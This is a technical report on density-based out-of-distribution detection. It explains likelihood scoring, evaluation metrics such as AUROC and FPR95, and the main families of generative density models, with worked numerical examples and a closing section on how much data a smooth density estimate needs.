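# Density-based out-of-distribution detection: how it works, what it costs and why it has trailed classifier-based methods

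## What the detector does, and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs, while a machine-learning model is in use, that do not come from the distribution behind its training data. Density-based detection, one of the older approaches, fits a probability model to the training data and flags any input to which that probability model gives a low likelihood.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of somebody uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of dishes, and the probabilities always add up to one. Because the list has no entry for "not food", the network labels the selfie as some dish, possibly with high confidence, and nothing in the output shows that the label is meaningless. This does little harm in a photo app, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection*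 (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points to medical diagnosis, where the same failure turns an unknown disease into a wrong diagnosis, and to driving software, which should hand control to a person when the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

Photos of the listed dishes, from the same source as the training photos, are in-distribution (ID). The selfie is OOD because it shows something that belongs to none of the training classes, which is called semantic shift. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks while the classes stay the same, such as a bowl of ramen photographed in bad light or with a different camera. If x is the input and y is its label, covariate shift changes only P(x), whereas semantic shift changes both P(y) and P(x). Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data (a dish missing from the list), while far-OOD inputs clearly do not (the selfie).

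Most work on OOD detection aims at semantic shift, since a good classifier should still recognize a known class in a badly lit photo. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk uses such as medical image classification, it may be better to reject any input that deviates from the training distribution, even if its class is known. The distinction matters for a density-based detector because a model of p(x) contains no labels. Either kind of shift can lower an input's likelihood, and you can't tell from the likelihood alone which one occurred.

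### Density, likelihood and bits per dimension

A density is probability per unit of volume, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak. To get a probability, you have to integrate the density over a region, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They use "log-likelihood" for the logarithm of the model's density at an input, whether or not the input resembles the training data, and that usage has become normal. The logarithm is needed because an image consists of thousands of numbers, and its density is typically too large or too small for a computer to store directly.

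For images, papers usually convert the log-likelihood to bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of input values, D.

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced an influential family of image models, interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value. A model that treats all 256 possible values as equally likely needs 8.00 bits. On CIFAR-10, a multivariate Gaussian needs 4.70, and the best network in that paper needs 3.00. Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in likelihood. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by one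 bit per dimension, they differ by 3,072 bits in all, so the model gives one of them 2³⁰⁷² times the likelihood of the other.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density model fitted to them directly can place ever narrower spikes on the integers from 0 to 255. Its likelihood then grows without limit, although it has learned nothing about images. The standard remedy, which *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes, is dequantization, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before fitting. Without this step or some equivalent, a reported likelihood means very little. The average log-likelihood of the noisy data is a lower bound on that of a discrete model of the original pixels. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, relate that discrete log-likelihood to the length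 of a lossless compression, which makes bits per dimension comparable between continuous and discrete models.

### The recipe

The basic detector takes four steps.

1. Fit a model p(x) to the ID training data.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of further ID data that played no part in the fitting.
3. Set the threshold at a low quantile of those scores, say the 5% quantile.
4. Flag every new input whose log-likelihood falls below the threshold.

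The second step needs held-out data because a model nearly always fits its training examples a little too well. The best network in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* scored 2.93 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 training images and 3.00 on the test images. This small gap per dimension adds up to about 215 bits per image. A threshold taken from the training scores would be too high and would flag more than 5% of ordinary inputs.

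The 5% is a policy choice about what share of good inputs the operator is willing to lose or send for checking, and it uses no OOD examples. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) set the threshold for a more elaborate score in the same way, by deciding how many validation examples to discard.

A one-dimensional Gaussian shows the whole procedure. Suppose the inputs are readings from a temperature sensor, and the fitted model has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is

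ln p(x) = −1.61 − (x − 20)²/8

The log-likelihood peaks at −1.61 for a reading of exactly 20. If the model is right, 5% of ordinary readings fall below 16.08 or above 23.92, the points 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. The log-likelihood at both points is −3.53, so that is the threshold. The detector passes a reading of 23, which scores −2.74, and flags a reading of 27, which scores −7.74.

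The single cut-off on the likelihood amounts to two cut-offs on the reading, and the detector accepts any value between them, whatever produced it. The method therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs fall where the fitted density is low. That is reasonable for a faulty thermometer but much less safe for images, because deep generative models (neural networks that learn the distribution of the data) can give OOD inputs higher likelihood than ID ones.

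Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) is an early statement of the idea for neural networks. Companies were reluctant to put these networks into routine use because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable, and one important source of error was input that differed significantly from the training data. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. According to Morningstar and colleagues, the model learned from four classes of data, with each input a vector of 16 numbers, and a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood picked out a fifth class. They add that this success may have been a coincidence, or may have depended on the small number of dimensions.

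In the same year as Bishop's work, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the "normal" states of a system, adding components as the data required. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, they used this mixture to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

To test a detector, researchers run it on ID inputs and on inputs from some other source, then measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, you move the threshold step by step and plot the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen OOD input, with half credit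 for ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives an FPR95 of about 0.95.

Suppose a fault in the sensor produces readings with a mean of 26 degrees and the same standard deviation of 2. The likelihood score then has an AUROC of 0.97, which seems close to perfect, but its FPR95 is 0.15, so the detector misses about one faulty reading in seven at the threshold worked out above. AUROC can make the detector look better than it is at the threshold in use, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose.

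Papers define FPR95 in two ways, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes, so their results are comparable only when they use the same definition. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) measures the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, as this report does. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph data, measures the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the faulty sensor, the first definition gives 0.15 and the second 0.18, and the gap can be much larger with less tidy distributions. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever group counts as positive.

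AUROC and FPR95 don't measure what fraction of alarms are real, which is likely the first thing an operator will want to know. That fraction depends on how rare OOD inputs are, and neither metric accounts for this. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the ID inputs. It flags 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

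In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, r the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If π rises from 1% to 10%, 67% of the same detector's alarms are correct, although its AUROC and FPR95 don't change. An operator usually can't change π, but can raise precision by lowering f, although the detector then catches fewer faults. If 1% of the sensor's readings are faulty, moving the threshold from the 5% quantile to the 1% quantile raises precision from 15% to 40% but reduces the share of faults caught from 85% to 66%.

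For this reason, some papers add a third summary, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which takes the share of OOD inputs into account. But its value also depends on which group counts as positive, and a random detector's score equals the share of positives. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, computes AUPR with each group as positive and reports the harmonic mean of the two. An AUPR from a test set that is half OOD is still little help in predicting performance on a stream where one input in a hundred is OOD.

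When inputs arrive over time, a detector that scores well on a benchmark can also fall short in deployment by raising the alarm late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on reinforcement-learning agents, injecting nine kinds of anomaly into their environments. For eight of the nine, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best false-positive rate. For some anomalies, though, a detector could separate clean from anomalous scores well and still be slow to cross the threshold calibrated for deployment. The choice of detector therefore depends on whether ranking, false alarms or delay matters most.

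### The rival, and the verdict against density models

The alternative is to take the score from the classifier instead of p(x). A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as the score and flagging an input when it is low. This detector needs no second model or further training, because the classifier already computes the score when it makes a prediction.

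Softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence, but a detector can still use them because it only needs ID inputs to score higher than OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but real digits mostly scored higher still, giving an AUROC of 0.90. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.95. Near-OOD inputs were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 when the OOD data were tweets but only 0.61 when they were weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

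The same experiments show how the rarity of OOD inputs affects AUPR. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.95 on both the scene photographs and one text task. OOD inputs made up 67% of the photograph test, where the AUPR for finding them was 0.97, and 7% of the text test, where it was 0.60.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing that detection does not strictly require a model of p(x). It also describes the baseline as still hard to beat five years later. Later classifier-based scores, such as the energy score, use the same network in other ways. All of these methods need a classifier and therefore labelled training data, which density-based detection does not need.

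Yang and colleagues end their review of density-based methods by saying that generative models can be "prohibitively challenging to train and optimize" and that their performance "can often lag behind" that of classification-based approaches. They kept the sentence when the survey appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2024. Attention has accordingly moved away from density-based methods. Lu and colleagues list probability-based methods as one of five families that train on ID data alone, and describe only three examples.

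The verdict makes two separate claims, since a model could require a lot of computation and still detect well. Yang and colleagues give no figures for either claim at that point, and their sentence is about generative models, which for images usually means large neural networks. They credit older, simpler density estimators with strong results on a wide range of anomaly-detection tasks, but say that these methods require too much computation and do not scale when the data is high-dimensional, as images are.

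## Choosing and fitting a model of the training data

A density-based detector needs a function p(x) that is never negative and integrates to one over all possible inputs. A neural network can easily output a positive number for each image, but making those numbers integrate to one over all possible images is harder. Without that constraint, training could raise the likelihood of the training data by raising p(x) everywhere. Model families differ mainly in how they handle this constraint, and that determines whether the detector gets an exact log-likelihood, a lower bound on it, or a value that is off by an unknown constant.

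Most families learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters θ to minimize the average negative log-likelihood of the n training examples.

loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ)

The true density would minimize this loss if the training data were unlimited. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that with a finite training set, a flexible enough model instead converges on a distribution that puts all its probability on the training examples. Classifiers can often fit their training labels perfectly and still work on new data, but a detector built on such a density model would flag every new input. Developers therefore limit the density model's flexibility, or stop training when the likelihood of held-out data stops rising.

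### Kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, usually a Gaussian of width h, on every training example and averages the bumps.

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, h²I)

The likelihood is exact, and the only thing to fit is h, the width of the bumps. Suppose the temperature sensor produced only three training readings, 18, 20 and 21 degrees. With h at 1 degree, the density is 0.23 at 20 degrees and 0.24 at 20.5. With h at 0.1, the density at 20 rises to 1.33, but at 20.5 it drops to 0.00001, even though 20.5 lies between two training readings. The bumps are now so narrow that the model has nearly memorized the data. It therefore gives held-out readings a low likelihood, which makes held-out likelihood a good guide for choosing h.

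Duarte and colleagues warn that kernel estimates often fail in very high dimensions. The estimates fail because each bump covers only its own neighbourhood. Cutting each axis into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells for three variables but 10³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so practically every new image is far from every training image. Kernel estimates remain useful once the input has been reduced to a few numbers. For example, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) fits them to three summary statistics of each image, using 10,000 random training examples.

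A Gaussian mixture replaces the n identical bumps with K larger ones, each with its own weight π, centre μ and covariance matrix Σ.

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

This likelihood is also exact. The model is usually trained with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which component produced each example and refitting each component to the examples it probably produced.

A Gaussian is hard to fit to images because its covariance matrix has D(D+1)/2 free entries, which is 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 and about 5 trillion for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The matrix can be made smaller by writing it as a diagonal plus a product UUᵀ, where U has few columns. *LAPLEX* (2026) fits a single Gaussian of this kind to 800 images at that resolution. Its structured U has 1,000 columns, but the model needs only 13.6 million parameters, fewer than the 15.7 million it would need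 with an ordinary U of 4 columns. The better objection to this approach is now that one Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, as its 4.70 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 showed. The older objection, that simple estimators don't scale to images, is no longer quite right.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit extends the mixture idea by nesting mixtures inside one another. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a network of three kinds of node:

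- An input node holds a distribution over one variable.
- A product node multiplies the values of its children.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, with weights that add up to one.

The value at the top node is p(x). It stays normalized because the children of a sum node must all cover the same variables and the children of a product node must have no variables in common. Every node is then a proper distribution over its own variables, and one pass from the bottom to the top gives the exact likelihood.

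Take a machine with two warning lights, A and B. In 30% of cases it is in a state where A is on with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, and otherwise the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Both lights are on with probability

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23

A model that treated the lights as independent would give 0.13. If the reading for B is missing, replacing B's input node with 1 gives the exact probability that A is on, 0.41. Few other deep models can score an incomplete record this easily.

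Training sets the weights and the input distributions by maximum likelihood. The two rules limit what a circuit of a given size can represent, which hurts performance on images. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) splits each 32-by-32 image into four quadrants, scores them separately and adds the log-likelihoods, which ignores any dependence between quadrants. Its model still needed fewer bits per dimension than the earlier circuits in the comparison, but the models also differed in how they were built and trained.

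### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model predicts one value at a time. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution is a product of one-dimensional ones.

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is a distribution over a single variable, so the network only has to normalize over that variable's values. For an 8-bit colour value, a softmax over 256 options does this. The likelihood is therefore exact, and maximum-likelihood training is ordinary classification with the next value as the class.

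PixelCNN, one of the models in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, processes an image row by row. Within each pixel, it predicts red from the earlier pixels, green from the earlier pixels and red, and blue from the earlier pixels, red and green. Masks on its convolution filters set some weights to zero so that each prediction depends only on earlier values, which lets a single forward pass produce every prediction. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) gives the output size as N × N × 3 × 256, which is 786,432 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. To score the image, you look up the probability of the actual value in each of the 3,072 groups of 256 and add the logarithms. Generating an image is much slower because the network needs each pixel before it can predict the next, but a detector only scores images.

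PixelCNN outputs probabilities of whole-number pixel values rather than densities, so it needs no dequantization. But its softmax treats the values 100 and 101 as unrelated categories. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that the softmax did better than a continuous distribution, but *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) found that it did substantially worse than distributions that respect the order of the values. The choice of output distribution can matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the best one in the 2026 comparison needed 3.02 bits per dimension, while a bitwise one needed 8.02, slightly worse than treating all 256 values as equally likely.

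The modeller also chooses the order of prediction. Every order gives a valid product, but Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) note in *Density estimation using Real NVP* that the order can be critical to training. Images, unlike text and time series, have no natural order.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from a normalized density p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. It learns an invertible function f that maps each input x to a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood of x.

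log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. If f stretches that volume, it covers more of the Gaussian and holds more probability, so the density at x is higher.

Training maximizes this expression directly. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* that the first term pulls every training example towards the centre of the Gaussian, and the second keeps f from mapping them all to the same point.

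Computing the determinant of an arbitrary D-by-D matrix takes about D³ operations, or 29 billion for one CIFAR-10 image. Designers avoid this by choosing functions whose Jacobian is triangular, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The classic example is the affine coupling layer of Dinh and colleagues, which splits the input into two parts, copies the first, and scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first.

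y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

In practice s and t are deep networks. They can be arbitrarily complex, because computing the determinant or the inverse doesn't require inverting s or t.

### One coupling layer on two numbers

Let the input be x = (1, 2), and let s(x₁) = −x₁/2 and t(x₁) = −x₁ stand in for the two networks. Then s(1) = −0.5 and t(1) = −1, and the output is

y₁ = 1
y₂ = 2 × exp(−0.5) − 1 = 2 × 0.607 − 1 = 0.213

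The Jacobian's top row is (1, 0) and its bottom row is (−1.607, 0.607). The entry −1.607 is the rate at which y₂ changes with x₁, and with real networks it would take the most work to compute. It doesn't affect the determinant, because it is multiplied by the zero in the top right corner. The determinant is 1 × 0.607 = 0.607, and its logarithm is −0.5, which is s(1).

The log-density of the output under a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is

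log p_Z(y) = −log(2π) − ½(1² + 0.213²) = −1.838 − 0.523 = −2.361

and the log-likelihood of the input is

log p(x) = −2.361 − 0.5 = −2.861

If s(1) were +0.5 and t(1) were adjusted to keep the output at (1, 0.213), the log-likelihood would be −1.861, one unit higher. A flow's likelihood therefore depends on the stretching as well as on where the input lands in the Gaussian.

To invert the layer, you compute x₂ = (0.213 + 1) × exp(0.5) = 2. Since the layer leaves x₁ unchanged, the next layer copies the second number and changes the first. The log-determinant of the whole stack is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

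### From Real NVP to transformer flows

Dinh and colleagues built Real NVP from coupling layers, each of which changes only part of the input, in a simple way. The model splits images alternately by a checkerboard pattern and by colour channel, and achieves 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Autoregressive flows are more flexible than coupling layers because they scale and shift each value by amounts that depend on all the earlier ones. Only one of the two versions, the masked autoregressive flow, suits a detector. According to *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019), it scores an input in one pass and needs D passes to generate one, while an inverse autoregressive flow needs D passes to score.

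TarFlow, by Zhai and colleagues, is a masked autoregressive flow built from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. It splits an image into small patches, and each block of the model reads them in the opposite order from the block before. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, it needed 2.99 bits per dimension, while earlier flows needed 3.69 or more.

A flow that achieves high likelihood does not necessarily generate good images. Zhai and colleagues got their record likelihood by training with only the usual dequantization noise, but generating from that model constantly caused numerical problems and produced no sensible images. To get good images, they had to add Gaussian noise during training, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.002 for dequantization noise, and then remove the noise from the generated images.

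Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that a flow trained with such noise gives exact likelihoods only for noisy data, because the change-of-variables formula does not cover the final denoising step. Anyone turning a published flow into a detector should therefore either add matching noise to each input before scoring it or choose a model trained for likelihood. Ruscio and colleagues also propose a flow that learns invertible maps between many noise levels and gives exact likelihoods for clean inputs.

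### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each input x is generated from a short hidden vector z. The model draws z from a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and a decoder network turns it into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. The likelihood of x is the average of p(x|z) over all possible z, weighted by p(z).

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With a neural decoder, this integral can't practically be computed exactly, and averaging over random draws from p(z) doesn't help much because almost every z contributes almost nothing. A second network, the encoder, therefore outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the hidden vectors that could plausibly have produced x. Using q(z|x) leads to the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

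log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from values of z sampled from the encoder's distribution. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from p(z) and penalizes the difference. Training adjusts both networks together to maximize the bound.

The bound is lower than log p(x) by the divergence between the encoder's proposal and the true distribution of z given x. For example, suppose z is a standard Gaussian, x is z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and we observe x = 2. The exact log-likelihood is −2.27, and the ideal proposal has mean 1 and variance 0.5. An encoder that outputs the correct mean but a variance of 1 gives a bound of −2.42.

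Importance sampling narrows the gap by drawing K hidden vectors from the encoder and weighting each one to correct for how much too often or too rarely the encoder proposes it.

log p(x) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x|zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x) ]

With K = 1, the average result is the ELBO. As K grows, the average rises towards the true log-likelihood, but each sample requires a decoder pass.

A VAE's ELBO may rank inputs differently from its likelihood. A constant gap between the two would not change the ranking, since it would lower every score equally. But the encoder has learned to make good proposals only for inputs like the training data, so there is no reason to expect the same gap on unfamiliar inputs.

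VAEs can fit images well despite the bound. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports between 2.43 and 2.76 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for recent VAEs, compared with 3.00 for the best network in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also turn random vectors into images, often more realistic ones than a VAE produces, but they are unsuited to this kind of detector because they give no tractable likelihood. A GAN's generator adds no noise to its output. Duarte and colleagues explain that when the random vector is shorter than the image, the generated images all lie on a thin surface in the space of possible images, and almost every real image lies off that surface and has a likelihood of zero. A GAN also has no encoder to find the vector behind a given image. The second network used in its training learns to tell real images from generated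 ones, so it is a classifier rather than a density model.

### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes an example x₀, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = α_t x₀ + β_t ε, and raises the share of noise with the time t until nothing of the example is left. The network s_θ estimates the score, which in this literature means the gradient of log p_t(x), the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. The denoising objective is

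loss(θ) = E ‖ s_θ(x_t, t) + ε/β_t ‖²

so apart from a sign and a scale, the network just predicts the noise that went in. Normalization is no longer a problem, because a constant factor in p disappears when you take the gradient of its logarithm.

The detector still needs p(x) itself. Early diffusion models gave only a lower bound on it, as a VAE does. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed how to compute a likelihood. If dx = f dt + g dw describes the gradual addition of noise, where w is random motion, then the following equation, which has no random term, produces the same distribution at every moment, provided the score is right.

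dx/dt = F(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s_θ(x, t)

To score an image, a numerical solver follows the probability flow equation from the image at time 0 to pure noise at time T. The log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density at the end point plus the change in log-volume along the way.

log p(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·F(x_t, t) dt

The integral serves the same purpose as the log-determinant in a flow. The divergence ∇·F is the trace of the Jacobian J of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. Computing it exactly would take one derivative calculation per input value at every step of the solver. Hutchinson's trace estimator needs only one calculation per step. You draw a random vector v whose entries are each 1 or −1 and compute vᵀJv. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the vector (1, 1) gives a + b + c + d and the vector (1, −1) gives a − b − c + d. Their average is a + d, the trace.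 The estimate is correct on average, but a single draw is noisy, so the same image can get a slightly different likelihood each time.

*StAD* (2026) replaces the random estimate with a learned one, which also reduces the computation needed for scoring. On CIFAR-10 the average changed by only about 0.02 bits per dimension, or 61 bits per image. Shifting every image's score equally would not affect a detector, but *StAD* also reports some variation from image to image, which can change the ranking.

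Song and colleagues reached 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a record at the time for comparable evaluations. Their equation gave 3.28 for an earlier diffusion model whose bound was 3.70 or 3.75, depending on the training loss. They call the likelihood exact, which is true apart from solver error and noise in the trace estimate, but only for the density that the equation defines, and that density may fit the data less well than the denoising loss suggests. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes two densities that the same network defines, one through random denoising and one through the probability flow equation. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that when the learned score is imperfect, a low denoising loss does not guarantee a good fit for the second density. Maximizing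 the likelihood under that density directly would require running the solver at every training step, so most developers train on the denoising loss.

Flow matching is a simpler way to get a similar equation. It draws a straight line from a noise sample ε to a training example z and trains a network u_θ to predict the line's direction from a random point on it.

loss(θ) = E ‖ u_θ((1 − t)ε + tz, t) − (z − ε) ‖²

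The likelihood then comes from the same kind of integral and trace estimate.

### Energy-based models

An energy-based model leaves the normalizing constant unknown. Its network assigns every input an energy E(x), which can be any number, and defines

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Nobody can compute Z for images, since the integral runs over all possible inputs. This is less of a problem for a detector than it sounds. For two inputs a and b,

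log p(a) − log p(b) = E(b) − E(a)

and Z has cancelled. Ranking by energy gives the same order, and so the same AUROC, as ranking by likelihood. A threshold at the 5% quantile of held-out scores also flags the same inputs. Z is needed only for bits per dimension, or for comparing the likelihoods of separate models, say one per class, because each model has its own constant.

Z causes more trouble in training. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters is

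∇_θ log p(x) = −∇_θ E(x) + E_{x′∼p}[∇_θ E(x′)]

so each step lowers the energy of a training example and raises the energy of samples x′ from the model itself. Those samples have to come from a long random walk, for example one that repeatedly moves an input a little way downhill in energy and adds noise. Dinh and colleagues note that for complex models nobody knows how long such a walk needs to converge, and that its samples are often highly correlated. A walk that is too short can leave low-energy regions unvisited. Training then never raises their energy, and the detector will accept any unfamiliar input that falls there.

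Denoising makes it possible to train without these samples. The gradient of log p with respect to x is −∇ₓE(x), which does not contain Z, and *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) uses this gradient to fit energies at several noise levels. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli also recover the normalizing constant in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025). They match the energy's gradients with respect to both the image and the noise level, which ties together the energies at different noise levels. At very high noise the data are almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian with a known density, and this fixes the constant, as *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) explains for a more general version of the method. The energy then gives a normalized log-likelihood, which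 the network can compute without solving an equation.

### Which family suits which data

For photographs, Zhai and colleagues collected published results on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, in bits per dimension.

| Family | Log-likelihood | Earliest model listed | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact | PixelCNN (2016), 3.83 | Routing Transformer (2021), 3.43 |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | Glow (2018), 3.81 | TarFlow (2024), 2.99 |
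| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound | Very Deep VAE (2021), 3.52 | Very Deep VAE (2021), 3.52 |
| Diffusion and flow matching | Bound, or estimate from the flow equation | Improved DDPM (2021), 3.54 | NFDM (2024), 3.20 |

The 0.21 gap between TarFlow and the best diffusion model is about 2,600 bits per image. Flows had looked like one of the weaker families, so their architecture seems to have limited them more than the underlying principle did. The VAE figure is a bound, so the true value could be somewhat better.

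A model that fits the training data better does not necessarily detect anomalies better. *MATCH* (2026), which looks for anomalies in the features of a trained network, compares flow matching with a Real NVP-style flow. The Real NVP-style flow fitted the features far worse, at 160.5 bits per dimension against 1.83 for flow matching, but it detected anomalies better than some of the other methods in the comparison.

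Current detection work on images mainly uses flows and diffusion models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses normalizing flows, and *The Signal in the Noise* uses a continuous flow, whose likelihood comes from an integral like the one above. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) applies a diffusion model and the probability flow equation to features. Diffusion and flow matching dominate image generation, so the most developed models are not the easiest to score. Normalizing flows are catching up in image generation. *STARFlow* (2025) extends them to high-resolution images, and *FARMER* (2025) combines a flow with an autoregressive transformer.

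Tables usually have far fewer columns than images have pixels, but they often mix categories with numbers and have missing entries. Mixture models and kernel density estimates are sensible first choices when the columns are few and numerical. Probabilistic circuits handle categories and missing entries better. Bhumika and colleagues test their circuits on tables and handwritten digits, but their method so far covers only discrete variables.

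An autoregressive model is the natural choice for sequences because the data already have an order, and each prediction can depend on everything before it. Flows are an alternative for numerical series, and *Generative Anomaly Detection for Time Series Datasets* (2022) uses a flow called Real NVP. A detector that scores text of varying length with an autoregressive model should divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so without the division the detector would flag long texts just for being long.

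## What the density model costs to train and run

A density model needs training data, compute for training and for scoring each input, and engineers' time. A method that needs little of one may need a lot of another. A kernel density estimate, for instance, needs almost no training but has to compare each new input with every training example. What an operator has to add also depends on what it already has. A density model doesn't need the labels that a classifier does, and a company that already runs an image generator has paid for most of a density model's training.

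### How much data a smooth density needs

Statisticians often measure the quality of an estimated density by its squared error, the squared difference from the true density integrated over all inputs. CMU's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, derives how fast this error can shrink as the training set grows. Suppose the true density is smooth, roughly in the sense that its second derivatives are bounded. A kernel density estimate with bumps of width h then goes wrong in two ways. Wide bumps blur the density, which contributes an error of order h⁴. Narrow bumps overlap few training examples, so the estimate depends heavily on which examples somebody happened to collect. This contributes an error of order 1/(nhᵈ), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. The best compromise is an h of order n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives

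squared error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d))

The notes also give a matching lower bound, which means that for any estimator, some density in this smooth class leaves an error of at least this order. The rate is therefore the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case, which statisticians call the minimax rate.

Halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data, where d is the number of variables. That is 2.4 times as much for the single reading of the temperature sensor and 11 times as much for ten variables. For the 3,072 values of an image in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it is 2⁷⁶⁹ times as much, or about 3 × 10²³¹.

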